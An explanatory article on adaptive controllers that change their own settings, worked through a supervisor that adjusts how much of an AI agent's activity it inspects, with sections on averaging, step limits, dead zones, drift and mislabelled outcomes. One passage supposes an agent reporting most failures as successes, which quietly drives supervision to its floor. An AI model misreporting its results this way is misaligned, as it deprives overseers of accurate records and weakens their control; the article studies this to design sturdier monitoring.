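# Self-updating controllers: bounded update rules and the risk of learning from misclassified outcomes

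## What a self-updating controller is

A controller is the part of a system that watches how the system behaves and adjusts it. A thermostat controls a boiler, and an autopilot controls an aircraft. A supervising program can control an AI agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and using software tools. Every controller has a few settings, which are numbers such as the temperature at which the boiler comes on or the share of an agent's commands that the supervisor inspects. Usually an engineer chooses the settings, and they stay fixed until the engineer changes them. A self-updating controller changes its own settings using an update rule, a formula that takes in the outcomes of recent attempts and returns a new value.

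*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the idea of a self-updating controller to Drenick and Shahbender, who in 1957 defined an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to perform better. Engineers wanted such systems for high-performance aircraft, which fly in widely varying conditions. A single fixed set of gains (a gain is how strongly a controller responds to an error) may limit an aircraft to a small part of the range of conditions in which it could otherwise fly.

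### The fast loop and the slow loop

In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues proposed a design with one loop inside another, and adaptive controllers have kept that plan ever since. The inner loop is ordinary feedback: it compares what the aircraft is doing with what the pilot commanded and moves the control surfaces. The outer loop compares the aircraft's actual response with a reference response, and uses the difference, e, to shift a parameter θ inside the inner loop. Their formula, which engineers came to call the MIT rule, is

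dθ/dt = −k × e × ∂e/∂θ

The last factor gives the direction and rate at which the error changes as θ increases. Because of the minus sign, the rule moves θ in the direction that reduces the squared error, at a speed set by the constant k.

The inner loop is fast and acts on the system many times with its current settings. The outer loop is slow and changes those settings. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) draw much the same distinction for generative AI in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, where they separate control, which changes the immediate course of an output, from adaptation, which carries the consequences into later behaviour. Mistakes last longer in the outer loop, because a bad change to the settings alters every later action until something reverses it, while a bad decision in the inner loop spoils only one action.

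### A supervisor with one setting

Suppose a company lets an AI agent repair faults in its software. In the fast loop, a supervisor program steps in on a share of the agent's actions, and this share, u, is the setting. The supervisor holds each of these commands, checks it, and either lets it run or sends it back.

After each repair the supervisor records y = 1 for a success or y = 0 for a failure and makes one update. It keeps an exponentially weighted average s of recent success, a running average in which the newest outcome gets weight λ = 0.1 and everything older shrinks by the factor 0.9:

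new s = 0.9 × s + 0.1 × y

The target for s is 0.9. The rule multiplies the shortfall, 0.9 − s, by 0.5 and adds the result to u, subject to two limits. The step limit prevents any single update from moving u by more than 0.05 in either direction. The value of u must also stay between 0.2 and 0.8. If an update would take it outside that range, the supervisor sets u to the nearer end, which is called clipping.

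Suppose u is 0.40 and s is 0.90, which is exactly on target, and the next repair fails. The average s drops to 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81. The shortfall is 0.09, and half of it is 0.045, which is within the step limit. So u rises to 0.445, which is within its range, and the supervisor now checks 44.5% of the agent's actions instead of 40%. If the following repair also fails, s falls to 0.729 and the formula gives an increase of 0.0855, but the step limit cuts this to 0.05, so u becomes 0.495. If the first repair had succeeded, s would have risen to 0.91 and u would have fallen to 0.395.

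The rule assumes that more checking produces more successful repairs, and nothing in the formula tests this. If the checks broke the repairs, the formula would still increase the number of checks. *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance* (Ziegler, 2026) deliberately creates roughly this situation.

These numbers are invented, but real systems use similar ones. *MemCalib* (2026), a study of how language-model agents use stored memories, sets each of eight thresholds to a weighted average of the newly computed value, with weight 0.1, and the old one, with weight 0.9. It never lets a threshold fall below 0.02, and doesn't update it when a batch yields fewer than 256 scores. Ziegler's running average uses a weight of 0.3. In *Let the Agent Steer* (2026), a language model proposes corrections to a system that tunes how a service ranks items, based on the twenty most recent episodes. Ordinary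 code then limits one type of correction to at most 0.1 in either direction. The model must cite particular episodes as evidence, and is allowed to propose no change.

### What moving the settings buys

The slow loop is useful because constants become outdated or were guesses in the first place. For example, *ASAP* (2026) describes a system that tunes machine-learning experiments and saves time by working ahead on predicted results. A threshold decides which predictions are close enough to keep. Bad predictions mislead the search if the threshold is too loose, and the system saves hardly any time if it is too tight. The right value differs from task to task, so a background process resets it every five rounds using the logs of the last five.

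Governor, the controller in *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026), is a fuller example and much closer to the supervisor above. In its fast loop, Governor labels each of an agent's steps as exploring, executing, planning or verifying, and checks the resulting sequence against a handful of rules. When a rule fires, Governor adds a warning to the model's next prompt, for instance that the agent has explored fourteen times in a row without progress. Every fifty runs, the slow loop compares success rates with and without each rule's warnings. If each side of the comparison has at least twenty runs, the loop tightens the rule's threshold where the warnings seem to help and loosens it where they seem to hurt.

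Several of the initial guesses were later revised or dropped. The limit on consecutive exploring steps rose from 8 to 12, because warnings between those two points had made almost no difference. Another threshold was lowered from 0.70 to 0.55, because the rule hardly ever fired at 0.70. Tasks of more than fifteen steps succeeded 97.4% of the time, so the slow loop flagged a rule that treated long runs as a sign of trouble, and the rule was switched off after a human review.

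The success rate rose from 88.1% of 101 runs before Governor to 94.3% of 246 runs after it. There were twelve failures before and fourteen after, all within eight days on a single system. Runs were not randomly assigned, and Deng acknowledges that the tasks or the user's habits may have changed in the meantime. Because the study compares Governor with no Governor, it can't separate the benefit of adjusting thresholds from the benefit of having warnings at all.

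The record that feeds the slow loop can also make rules look more effective than they are. Runs in which some rule fired succeeded 96.4% of the time, compared with 86.8% for runs in which none fired. Deng explains that the second group consists mostly of short tasks, and their failures came in the first few steps, before any rule could fire. Any rule that needs a long run to fire will look good in a plain comparison like this. Deng's estimates from past runs with similar features can correct for this only as far as those features capture the difference between the groups.

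### What the record can get wrong

The slow loop's only information about the agent's work is an outcome label, which records whether an episode succeeded or failed, or what caused its result. In the running example, the label is the 1 or 0 that the supervisor writes after each repair. The easiest way to assign the label is to trust the agent's closing message and write 1 whenever the agent reports the fault fixed. If the fault is still there, that 1 is a false success. A good repair recorded as 0, perhaps because the agent's report was garbled, is a false failure.

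An outcome is verified when something other than the controller's own judgement has checked its label. For example, if the supervisor labels an outcome 1, it becomes a verified success when an engineer tries to reproduce the original fault and finds that it no longer occurs. The supervisor rereading the same closing message would not verify the label.

A correct label can still mislead if it comes from a period of distress, meaning overload, repeated failure or attack, when outcomes do not represent ordinary operation. The term does not imply feelings. Suppose the company's test server goes down for an afternoon and ten repairs in a row time out. An engineer could verify all ten zeros, but they would be evidence about the server and of little use in judging whether checking 40% of the agent's actions is enough. Whether a label is verified is therefore a separate question from whether it was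 recorded during distress.

The central risk of a self-updating controller is that an error in the record changes its behaviour. If the supervisor had recorded the first failed repair as 1 instead of 0, u would have fallen to 0.395 instead of rising to 0.445. Supervision would then be five percentage points lower than it should be just after the agent failed, and the wrong label would also affect later updates because it stays in the average. With a fixed u, the same error would have no effect until somebody read the log.

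Wrong labels are not unusual when language models do the labelling. *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback* (2026), which concerns agents that rewrite their own prompts, notes that model judges are known to favour answers in a certain position, long answers and their own output. It concludes that an agent should edit its prompts based on accumulated evidence rather than after every reported error. Ji and colleagues warn that poor critique or unstable verification can lead a self-correcting system away from a good answer.

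Even with perfect labels, a self-updating controller can become unstable. Annaswamy and Fradkov recount that engineers soon found the MIT rule could make a system unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged far enough behind the measured error. Later rules came with proofs of stability, but by the early 1980s it was clear that these rules could also fail under outside disturbances or when the model left out some of the real system's dynamics.

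### Gubernaut: reacting without learning

Many controllers adapt in the everyday sense without updating themselves in the sense meant here. *Gubernaut* (Sharma, 2026) presents one such controller, which keeps language-model agents calm when users provoke them and is a good comparison for the supervisor. The source needs some care because it is a July 2026 preprint whose only author founded the project. Sharma also writes that outsiders can recompute the controller's internal state exactly from the published logs. That computation needs the controller's constants, which the paper withholds, so the claim holds only if they are available elsewhere. Gubernaut Research now distributes an open-source version of the controller, aimed at cutting off runaway agent loops.

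The mechanism itself is simple. A small language model rates each incoming message for intensity I, from 0 to 1, and for valence v, from −1 (hostile) to +1 (friendly). The controller, which is plain code and never reads the text, computes

P = I × max(0, −v)

new arousal = clip(arousal + g × P − d)

Here g is a fixed gain and d is a fixed decay. A message with intensity 0.8 and valence −0.5 gives P = 0.4, while a friendly message of the same intensity gives P = 0. Repeated hostility therefore raises arousal, and the decay lowers it once the hostility stops. When arousal is high, the controller instructs the agent to respond to the evidence rather than mirror the hostility, and it reduces the randomness of the agent's wording if the model provider allows it. In one test series with GPT-5.5, arousal fell from 0.293 to 0.142 over three conciliatory turns.

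Sharma tested four models, each of which also judged the replies of all four. The judges rated the controlled replies calmer in 15 of the 16 pairings of judge and model, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. No human panel has repeated the ratings. Sharma has also not yet compared the controller with a fixed instruction to stay calm, so it is unclear how much of the effect requires a feedback loop.

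Arousal follows incoming messages, and its formula doesn't include whether a reply turned out well. This distinguishes it from the running example's slow loop, which it resembles in that it depends on history, decays and gets clipped. The gain, the decay and the thresholds stay the same however many hostile conversations the controller has. Sharma states that the controller has no learned parameters, and the same sequence of ratings always produces the same response.

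That has a drawback, as the project's log of failures shows. The first version had no valence input and added up only intensity, so it treated sincere apologies, which are intense, as continued pressure. In a scripted test with four turns of provocation followed by three of apology and cooperation, arousal rose on the apologies. Left unchanged, the controller would have kept making this mistake. Sharma added the valence term, kept the pass mark fixed in advance, and tested the repair on apologies with new wording. This time arousal fell on every one.

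The repair then exposed another fault. The controller's state recovered but the agent's replies stayed defensive, so Sharma added a short window in which the controller signals to the agent that the tension is over. This window opened in the middle of attacks, so Sharma restricted it to messages without hostile valence. In a sense, then, Gubernaut does have a slow loop, in which Sharma makes one change at a time and writes down beforehand what would count as success.

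That arrangement protects against failures like one recorded in another log entry. During development, the test harness, the program that feeds in test cases and collects the scores, silently dropped the valence field, so P was zero on every turn and the calming response never engaged. The scores still passed because the agent's default instructions, restrained self-description and lower randomness setting had made the replies calm without any contribution from arousal. Sharma found the gap and fixed it with one line of code. On the re-run, the calming response engaged in all 42 cases that called for it and in none of the nine neutral ones.

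Because the constants were fixed, the fault only meant repeating a test. The success labels were correct, but the record gave the wrong cause. An update rule using those scores would have kept the gain the same or slightly reduced it, based on runs in which the gain had only multiplied zeros.

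## Averaging recent outcomes and limiting each change

The choice of average in the supervisor's update rule determines how much evidence each change in u is based on, and the limits restrict how far u can move when that evidence is wrong.

### How the average weighs the past

Write y(n) for the outcome of the nth repair and s(n) for the average after it. The rule is

s(n) = (1 − λ) × s(n − 1) + λ × y(n)

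The same formula produced s(n − 1) one repair earlier. Substituting it, then s(n − 2), and so on back to the starting value s(0), gives

s(n) = λ × y(n) + λ(1 − λ) × y(n − 1) + λ(1 − λ)² × y(n − 2) + … + (1 − λ)ⁿ × s(0)

An outcome that is k repairs old therefore has weight λ(1 − λ)ᵏ. With λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. These weights and the weight of s(0) add up to 1, so s always stays between 0 and 1. The program needs to store only one number, not a list of past repairs, which is one reason such averages are used in, for example, the timers that decide when an internet connection resends lost data.

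The half-life h is the age at which an outcome has lost half its original weight. Setting (1 − λ)ʰ = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives

h = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − λ)

An outcome's weight halves after about 7 repairs when λ = 0.1 and about 34 when λ = 0.02. The starting value, which is the engineer's first guess, loses weight at the same rate. After twenty repairs it still makes up 12% of the average when λ = 0.1 and 67% when λ = 0.02.

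A slow average is steadier, though, and the same weights show by how much. Suppose the agent's true success rate stays at 0.9 and each repair succeeds or fails independently of the others. A single outcome then has variance 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance of a weighted sum of independent outcomes is the variance of one outcome times the sum of the squared weights. In the long run that sum is

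λ² × (1 + (1 − λ)² + (1 − λ)⁴ + …) = λ² / (1 − (1 − λ)²) = λ / (2 − λ)

For λ = 0.1 the factor is 0.053, so s has a standard deviation of about 0.07. For λ = 0.02 the factor is 0.010 and the standard deviation is about 0.03. A plain average of N outcomes has 1/N of the variance of one outcome, so the fast average is only as precise as a plain average of 19 repairs, and the slow average as precise as one of 99, no matter how many repairs the supervisor has recorded. With λ = 0.1, an s of 0.83 is consistent with an agent that still succeeds 90% of the time. If failures come in clusters, the real spread is wider than the formula gives.

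### What λ does to the setting

The supervisor moves u by half the shortfall after every repair. The table compares the two values of λ, with both cases starting from s = 0.90 and u = 0.40.

| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in u right after one failure | +0.045 | +0.009 |
| Highest u if only successes follow that failure | 0.546 | 0.440 |
| Repairs until u reaches 0.80 if the success rate drops to 0.7 | 11 | 21 |

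The last row assumes that s follows its expected path exactly and that extra checking does not improve the success rate. The slow average takes about twice as long to respond to a real decline, but a single failure changes u much less.

In the middle row, one failure raised u by a total of 0.146, rather than 0.045. After the failure, s was 0.81 and stayed below the target through the next six successes, so the rule raised u again after each of them. Ignoring the limits, each failure eventually adds a total of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to u and each success eventually subtracts 0.05, whatever the value of λ. A smaller λ spreads the same total change over more repairs.

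So averaging alone can't keep u at a sensible value. At a true success rate of 0.9, there are nine successes to each failure, so the pushes on u cancel on average. But their sum over 100 repairs has a standard deviation of 1.5, which is more than the full range from checking nothing to checking everything. u's own effect on the agent should keep u steady, because more checking produces more successes, which bring u down again. If that effect is weak, only the limits restrain u.

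Instead of picking a single λ, the supervisor could keep two averages and use the difference between them. The robot controller in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) does this with its sensor features, using one average that is ten times as slow as the other. If the supervisor used λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.02, one failure would take its averages from 0.90 to 0.81 and 0.882, a gap of 0.072. The gap closes once both averages settle, so it is good for detecting a recent change but can't identify an agent that has been mediocre for months.

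### Five ways to limit an update

The fixed range from 0.2 to 0.8 limits the total effect of any number of wrong updates. The supervisor will always check at least a fifth of the agent's actions, however misleading the record is. The drawback is that the best value may lie outside the range. If the agent deteriorates so badly that the company ought to check 95% of its actions, the rule will stop at 80%, and if the agent becomes flawless, the company will still pay to check 20%.

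Clipping the stored value, and not only the number the supervisor acts on, prevents a problem that control engineers call windup. Suppose the supervisor left the stored value unclipped. During a long run of successes with s close to 1, the rule subtracts nearly 0.05 per repair, so about ten repairs would take the stored value from 0.20 to −0.30 while the supervisor kept checking 20% of actions. If the agent then began to fail, the stored value would have to rise by 0.50 before checking increased, which takes ten updates at the step limit. Windup at the upper limit wastes effort. With a stored value of 1.30 and s at 0.92, the rule subtracts 0.01 per repair, so the supervisor would keep checking 80% of actions for another fifty repairs. When the supervisor clips the stored value, u starts to move on the first update that points back into the range.

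Even when each change is limited, the stored value needs its own limit. Sortify, the ranking system in *Let the Agent Steer*, has penalty weights that set how heavily its search penalizes a breach of a business constraint, such as too large a fall in orders. Its language model may at most double a weight in one round. At six rounds a day, seven doublings would raise a weight from 1,000 to 128,000 in little more than a day, so Sortify also keeps the stored weights between a floor and a ceiling, for example 1,000 and 80,000.

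With a step limit of 0.05, u needs at least eight updates to rise from 0.40 to 0.80, and at least four to fall from 0.40 to 0.20. During those updates, a person may notice that something is wrong, or better evidence may arrive. The limit also slows the response when the change is real and urgent.

Another, less obvious defect of the supervisor's step limit is that it slows only increases in supervision. The limit is 0.05 in both directions, but s can't exceed 1, so the largest decrease the formula can produce is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Increases can be as large as 0.45 before the limit cuts them. Over many updates, this biases u downwards, and a company worried about unsupervised failures would want the reverse. Sortify's routine adjustment of the penalty weights does go the other way, raising a weight by 28% after a breach and lowering it by 8% after a round without one. The Sortify team reasons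 that a breach is worse than a constraint that is a little too tight.

An engineer could also reduce the factor 0.5, which would shrink every step, not only the large ones. Stepanyan and Krishnakumar describe the equivalent trade-off in adaptive control in *Input and Output Performance of M-MRAC in the Presence of Bounded Disturbances*. Faster adaptation shrinks the gap between a system and its reference response, but in conventional designs it also causes rapid oscillations in the control signal, which can damage actuators or set off dynamics that the designer's model left out. They damp the oscillations by letting the reference response move part of the way towards the system while the gap is large.

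A dead zone keeps the rule from reacting to noise. A natural width for the supervisor is one standard deviation of s, or 0.07 with λ = 0.1. One failure from s = 0.90 creates a shortfall of 0.09 and still raises u, but one success no longer lowers it. The rule lowers u only when s passes 0.97, which takes twelve successes in a row from 0.90. The drawback is that an error inside the zone can last. If the agent settles at a success rate of 0.85, s will spend much of its time inside the zone and the rule will often do nothing, although the company asked for 0.90. A steadier average allows a narrower dead zone. With λ = 0.02, a width of 0.03 gives the same protection against noise.

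Leakage moves the setting slightly back towards a default at every update. Suppose the agent's success rate can't exceed 0.88 at any level of checking. The rule then adds an average of 0.01 to u after every repair, and u climbs from 0.40 to 0.80 in about forty repairs for no benefit. If each update also subtracted 5% of the distance between u and 0.40, u would settle near 0.60, where the increase and the leakage are equal. But leakage also reduces useful increases. If the agent needs u = 0.70 to succeed 90% of the time, leakage subtracts 0.015 per repair even when s is exactly on target, so u falls until the shortfall in s is large enough to offset the leakage. The agent therefore stays slightly below the target, and during quiet periods the controller gradually loses its earlier adjustments as u drifts back towards the default.

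The remaining safeguard is to require a minimum number of outcomes before any update. If the supervisor waited for twenty repairs and took their plain average, the standard deviation of that average would be 0.067 at a success rate of 0.9, about the same as the fast running average eventually reaches. Waiting prevents the first few outcomes, or an untested starting value, from moving the setting. But the old setting stays in force during the wait, even if it is a bad one. If the company kept a separate u for a type of repair that came up once a week, it would wait almost five months for the first update.

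Requiring a minimum number of outcomes protects less than it appears to when the outcomes are not independent. *MemCalib* uses its eight thresholds while training a language model, to filter out weak signals when it assigns credit or blame to individual tokens (the word fragments that a model writes). After each batch of 512 responses, it moves a threshold towards the 75th percentile of the batch's scores if there are at least 256 scores. But each score belongs to a token, and one long response can contain hundreds of tokens. A pool of 256 scores might therefore come from very few responses, and scores from the same response probably resemble each other.

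### Parameter drift

Control engineers use several of these limits to prevent parameter drift, in which a small persistent disturbance pushes an adaptive estimate further and further away from any useful value. Sanei and French (2004), in *Towards a performance theory of robust adaptive control*, analyse it in about the simplest system that shows it:

dx/dt = θ × f(x) + control + d

control = −a × x − θ̂ × f(x)

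dθ̂/dt = α × x × f(x)

The controller has to hold x at zero. The constant θ is unknown, and θ̂ is the controller's running estimate of it. The function f is known, and d is an external disturbance. The positive constant a sets the strength of the ordinary feedback, and the positive constant α sets the speed of learning.

If f(x) = x, the last line becomes dθ̂/dt = α × x², which is never negative, so θ̂ can never decrease. Without a disturbance, the controller brings x to zero and θ̂ stops growing. If d is a nonzero constant, however, the system has no equilibrium, because θ̂ stops changing only when x = 0, and there the disturbance pushes x away again. Sanei and French prove that if x stays bounded and does not change too abruptly, then x goes to zero while θ̂ grows without bound.

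That combination makes drift hard to notice, because the output keeps improving. For large θ̂, x settles near d / (a + θ̂ − θ), so a larger estimate means a smaller error. The smaller error slows the growth of θ̂ to roughly the cube root of time. Reaching twice a given estimate takes about eight times as long, but the estimate never stops growing. As it grows, the controller becomes extremely sensitive. If the disturbance suddenly changes sign, the rate at which the control signal changes jumps by an amount proportional to θ̂, and a real actuator may be too slow to follow.

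The supervisor has a similar problem with the agent that can't exceed 0.88. The shortfall is only 0.02, well within the noise of the fast average, but if u weren't limited to a range, it would pass 100% in about sixty repairs. The cases differ in that u can move in both directions and doesn't make s look better as it grows. In both, though, the rule keeps adding up an error that no value of the setting will remove.

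Projection stops drift by confining the estimate θ̂ to the interval from −θmax to θmax. When θ̂ reaches the edge and the formula would push it further out, projection sets its rate of change to zero. When the formula would move θ̂ back inside, θ̂ follows it immediately. This is the same as clipping the supervisor's stored u. To choose θmax, the designer must know how large the true θ could be. All signals then stay bounded, and x converges to zero if there is no disturbance, but even a tiny disturbance can prevent this convergence.

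A dead zone stops the learning whenever x lies between −dmax/a and dmax/a, where dmax is the largest disturbance the designer expects. The width comes from the proof of stability, which tracks an energy-like quantity that combines x² with the squared error of the estimate. While the controller is learning, this quantity changes at the rate −a × x² + x × d. Outside the zone the first term is larger, so the quantity shrinks. Inside it the disturbance could account for everything the controller observes, and learning from x would partly mean learning from d. The drawback is that x converges only to the zone, not to zero, even if the disturbance later disappears. The estimate can still drift if the zone is too narrow, as it does when Sanei and French simulate a disturbance of 100 with a = 1 and use a zone of 10 instead of the 100 that the formula requires.

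Leakage needs neither bound. Stepanyan and Krishnakumar subtract a small multiple of each estimate from its own rate of change, and prove that every signal in the system then stays bounded under any bounded disturbance. This pulls the estimates towards a default of zero, and the error that their proof allows for grows as the true values get further from that default. They also mention bursting, a different failure of adaptive systems that occurs when the incoming signals vary too little.

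### Which bound the designer knows

Sanei and French also compare projection with dead zones. They score each controller by its worst case over a set of starting points, values of θ and disturbances. The score is the sum of the largest x, the largest control signal and the largest rate of change of the control signal, so violent corrections count against a controller even if they hold x close to zero.

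They prove that the dead zone does better than projection if the designer's bound on the disturbance is valid and the bound on θ is loose enough. Projection changes nothing until the estimate reaches the edge of the permitted set, so the estimate can drift far when that edge is very distant. They also prove that projection does better if the bound on the disturbance is loose enough and the uncertainty about θ is large enough for the system to be unstable without learning. The dead zone is then so wide that x has to grow very large before the controller starts to learn. In both cases, the ratio between the two scores grows without limit as the loose bound gets looser.

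The theorems apply only when one bound is sufficiently loose. They don't settle the case in which both bounds are moderately good, or cover a controller that uses both methods. The main proofs also concern a system with one variable and one unknown. *Towards a performance theory of robust adaptive control* (Sanei, 2003), the doctoral thesis behind the article, extends the comparison to certain linear systems and to chains of integrators. It also develops a dead zone with hysteresis to reduce chattering, the rapid switching of learning on and off that can occur at the edge of an ordinary dead zone.

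The supervisor is not one of these systems, so the theorems apply to it only as a useful analogy. In the Southampton results, generous margins make each method fail, so a very wide range for u or a very wide dead zone may not be the safe choice an engineer expects. The company can set both margins fairly tightly and use both methods, because it decides how much checking it will tolerate and can work out the noise in s from λ and the success rate.

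### Limits in recent systems

*Separating Diagnosis from Control* (Zhong, Su and Witbrock, 2026) compares a controller that limits each change with one that doesn't, but the two also choose new values differently, so the comparison is not direct evidence that step limits improve results. The study simulated a care home with 30 residents over 200 days. Every seven days a language model rated the loneliest residents, and a controller used the ratings to adjust three settings: the intensity of social events, the loneliness at which a resident qualifies for home visits, and the probability of a visit. In one version, fixed formulas changed the settings by at most 0.05 at a time. In another, a language model chose any new values within the permitted ranges. Mean loneliness at the end, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.607 with the formulas, 0.687 with the language model, 0.674 with settings that never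 changed, and 0.717 with no intervention. Each figure is an average of four runs.

Zhong and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to the cap, which they say prevents instability. Their experiment can't show this, because the language-model version lacked both the cap and the formulas. Letting a language model choose its own values under the same cap would have separated the two effects, but none of the five conditions did this. Zhong and colleagues also tried caps of 0.03 and 0.08 on two of the runs, and the results were identical to those with 0.05, probably because the cap appears explicitly only in the formula for social events, which was never triggered. The intensity of social events stayed at 1.0 in every run.

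A simpler explanation for the good result is that the formulas made home visits more generous. They can only make more residents eligible and make visits more likely, and both settings moved in that direction until they reached their bounds, at about day 134 and day 176. Visits reduce loneliness in the simulation, and the score does not penalize them. A policy fixed at those bounds from the first day might have done as well or better, but the fixed policy in the comparison used the original, less generous values. The study does show that this particular set of formulas chose the numbers better than this particular model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

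The robot controller of Jayasinghe and colleagues combines nearly every kind of limit. A fixed, trained policy moves a simulated robot, while a second component learns corrections for problems such as weakened motors or a change in friction. The controller keeps a running average of reward with weight 0.1. If the average falls more than 0.3 below its best past value, or fails to improve for 100 steps, the controller moves the learning rates, the strength of the corrections and a few other settings towards cautious targets. When neither condition holds, these settings decay back to their baselines. The multipliers for learning rate and strength must stay between 0.5 and 2. Learning stops while the tracking error is below 0.25, and the controller clips both the stored weights and the corrections it sends to the joints. The best past value may be a poor reference because it can only rise, so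 a single lucky stretch can set a standard that ordinary operation won't meet.

An ablation, a test with one component removed, gives a rough idea of how much the slow loop contributes. Without the loop, a simulated running robot's return fell by 19% under motor faults, but only by 5% under increased joint damping and 3% under increased friction. The last two differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Because the test removes the whole slow loop, it does not measure the separate effects of the bounds or the dead zone. Jayasinghe and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of stability, although they saw no instability in their simulations.

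Sortify limits the changes a language model can propose. The system predicts how a gain in offline tests will carry over to live traffic, using a straight line with a slope and an intercept. After each round, ordinary code shifts the intercept by 0.2 times the latest prediction error. This is an averaging rule with a half-life of about three rounds, and the Sortify team estimates that it needs about fifteen rounds, or more than two days, to recover 95% of the way from a sudden change. To shorten the delay, the language model may shift the intercept by 0.05 or 0.1 at once.

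A proposal must pass several checks before it changes any settings. The prompt gives the permitted ranges, and a parser extracts the proposal from the model's output. Code then discards malformed entries, rejects unknown relationships between metrics, and clips the numbers regardless of the prompt. If the model times out or returns nothing readable, the settings stay the same and the round continues. Under a freeze rule, Sortify also leaves the penalty weights unchanged for one round after a large correction to its predictions, because changing both at once would make it hard to tell which change caused the result.

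These checks constrain the penalty weights more tightly than the intercept. The published list includes a floor and ceiling for the stored weights but not for the stored intercept, so ten permitted jumps of 0.1 in the same direction could move the intercept by 1. The routine correction would counteract such a run and may be enough to contain it. In the first live experiment, sales value relative to a control group rose from −3.6% to +9.2% over seven rounds. That result reflects the whole system, so it can't show what any one check contributed. The Sortify team lists remaining oscillation in the parameters as a limitation.

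### When a setting rests at its bound

None of Sortify's checks tests whether a proposed correction is right, and neither do the other limits in this section. They can make a wrong update smaller or later, but they don't correct its direction. If the supervisor's checks are breaking the repairs, the step limit makes u take at least eight updates to rise from 0.40 to 0.80, instead of one or two. After that, u stays at 0.80 and the checks keep breaking repairs. Bounded corrections can even be worse than none. Under some of the most severe faults, simulated four-legged and humanoid robots did worse with the corrections of Jayasinghe and colleagues than with the original policy alone, although every correction was within its limits.

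A setting that stays at its bound is therefore a reason to investigate. If u stays at 0.80 and s remains below the target, the right value may lie above 0.80, or u may have no influence on whatever is causing the failures. More checking may also be making matters worse, or the record may be wrong. These cases look the same in a log that contains only u, so the supervisor should also log the change that the formula produced before clipping, and alert an engineer when that change would have moved u past its bound for, say, twenty repairs in a row.

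Such an alarm is informative only if the limit is rarely reached. *MemCalib* also caps the extra credit or blame any single token can receive at four times the average, and in 99.84% of the cases where the method singles out tokens, at least one of them reaches the cap. Reaching this cap is part of the method's normal operation, so an alarm attached to it would go off in nearly all of these cases.

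The lower bound is harder to interpret. Ten recorded successes in a row take u from 0.40 to 0.20, and an agent with a true success rate of 0.9 has a 35% chance of producing ten in a row, so the company can infer very little from a brief period at the lower bound. If u stays there for a long time, the agent may have become very reliable, or it may be failing often and reporting success every time.

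## How mislabelled outcomes bias the update

Mislabelled outcomes shift the supervisor's average by an amount that depends on the agent's true success rate, p, and two error rates. The false-success rate, a, is the share of real failures that the supervisor records as successes. The false-failure rate, b, is the share of real successes that it records as failures.

The supervisor writes a 1 either because a repair worked and it recorded the result correctly, which has probability p(1 − b), or because a repair failed and it recorded the result wrongly, which has probability (1 − p)a. Adding the two gives

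recorded success rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

Suppose the agent is exactly on target at p = 0.9, with a = 0.02 and b = 0.2. Out of 1,000 repairs, 900 succeed, and the supervisor records 720 of these as successes and 180 as failures. Of the 100 repairs that fail, it records 2 as successes. The recorded success rate is therefore 0.722.

More data does not remove the bias. Each new outcome has an expected value of 0.722, and the weights in the average add up to 1, so s settles around 0.722 for any λ. A smaller λ only reduces the spread, from a standard deviation of about 0.10 with λ = 0.1 to about 0.045 with λ = 0.02. The slower average looks more trustworthy because it is steadier, but it is just as biased.

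Suppose stepping in doesn't change the agent's success rate, and an engineer resets u to 0.30 after s has settled. The shortfall is 0.9 − 0.722 = 0.178. Half of that is 0.089, which the step limit reduces to 0.05. If s stays close to 0.722, u rises by 0.05 at each update, reaches its ceiling of 0.80 after ten updates, and stays there, even though the agent has been on target throughout.

Using a better agent would not fix this. With b = 0.2, even an agent that never fails has a recorded success rate of only 0.80, so the supervisor still adds 0.05 after a typical repair. In the long run, every agent's recorded rate stays below the target of 0.9, so u ends up at its ceiling.

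Mislabelling also makes real changes look smaller. The formula multiplies p by 1 − a − b, which is 0.78 here, so a fall in the true rate from 0.9 to 0.7 appears as a fall from 0.722 to 0.566, though by then u cannot move any further in response anyway.

### Random and one-sided errors

Subtracting p from the recorded rate gives the bias:

bias = a(1 − p) − bp

In the example this is 0.002 − 0.18 = −0.178. An agent with p = 0.9 produces nine successes for every failure, so a false-failure rate biases the update nine times as much as an equal false-success rate. With p = 0.5 the two would bias it by equal amounts.

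Random label flips pull every recorded success rate towards 0.5 rather than cancelling out. Thermometer errors often cancel because any reading can be too high or too low, but a success can only be misrecorded as something worse, and a failure only as something better. If the supervisor flipped every label with probability 0.1, regardless of the result, the recorded rate at p = 0.9 would be 0.82, and the 0.08 shortfall would push u up.

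The errors cancel only when false successes are as numerous as false failures. If the agent's true success rate is p = 0.9 and 2% of its successes are recorded as failures (b = 0.02), this requires 18% of its failures to be recorded as successes (a = 0.18). If p then falls to 0.7 and the error rates stay the same, the recorded success rate is 0.74.

One-sided errors bias the update in one direction. Suppose the supervisor relies on the agent's closing messages, and the agent succeeds half the time but reports 90% of its failures as successes. With a = 0.9 and b = 0, the recorded success rate is 0.95. The rule subtracts 0.025 per repair, so u falls from 0.40 to its floor in eight repairs. False successes are harder to notice than false failures, because whoever pays for checking 80% of the agent's actions may ask why, while a log full of successes gives nobody a reason to investigate.

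Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) tested random errors directly, in a setting where a wrong label can make a policy less safe. Their method, PreSA, presented in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, learns a policy only from a fixed collection of past behaviour. The collection consists of 10,000 pairs of short segments. One label per pair identifies the segment that earned more reward, and each segment is also labelled safe or unsafe. They flipped a randomly chosen share of the safety labels, trained a policy on the result, and measured the policy's safety cost in simulation, where a cost above 1 breaks the safety limit.

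| Safety labels flipped | BallRun | BallCircle | DroneRun | DroneCircle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 1.20 |
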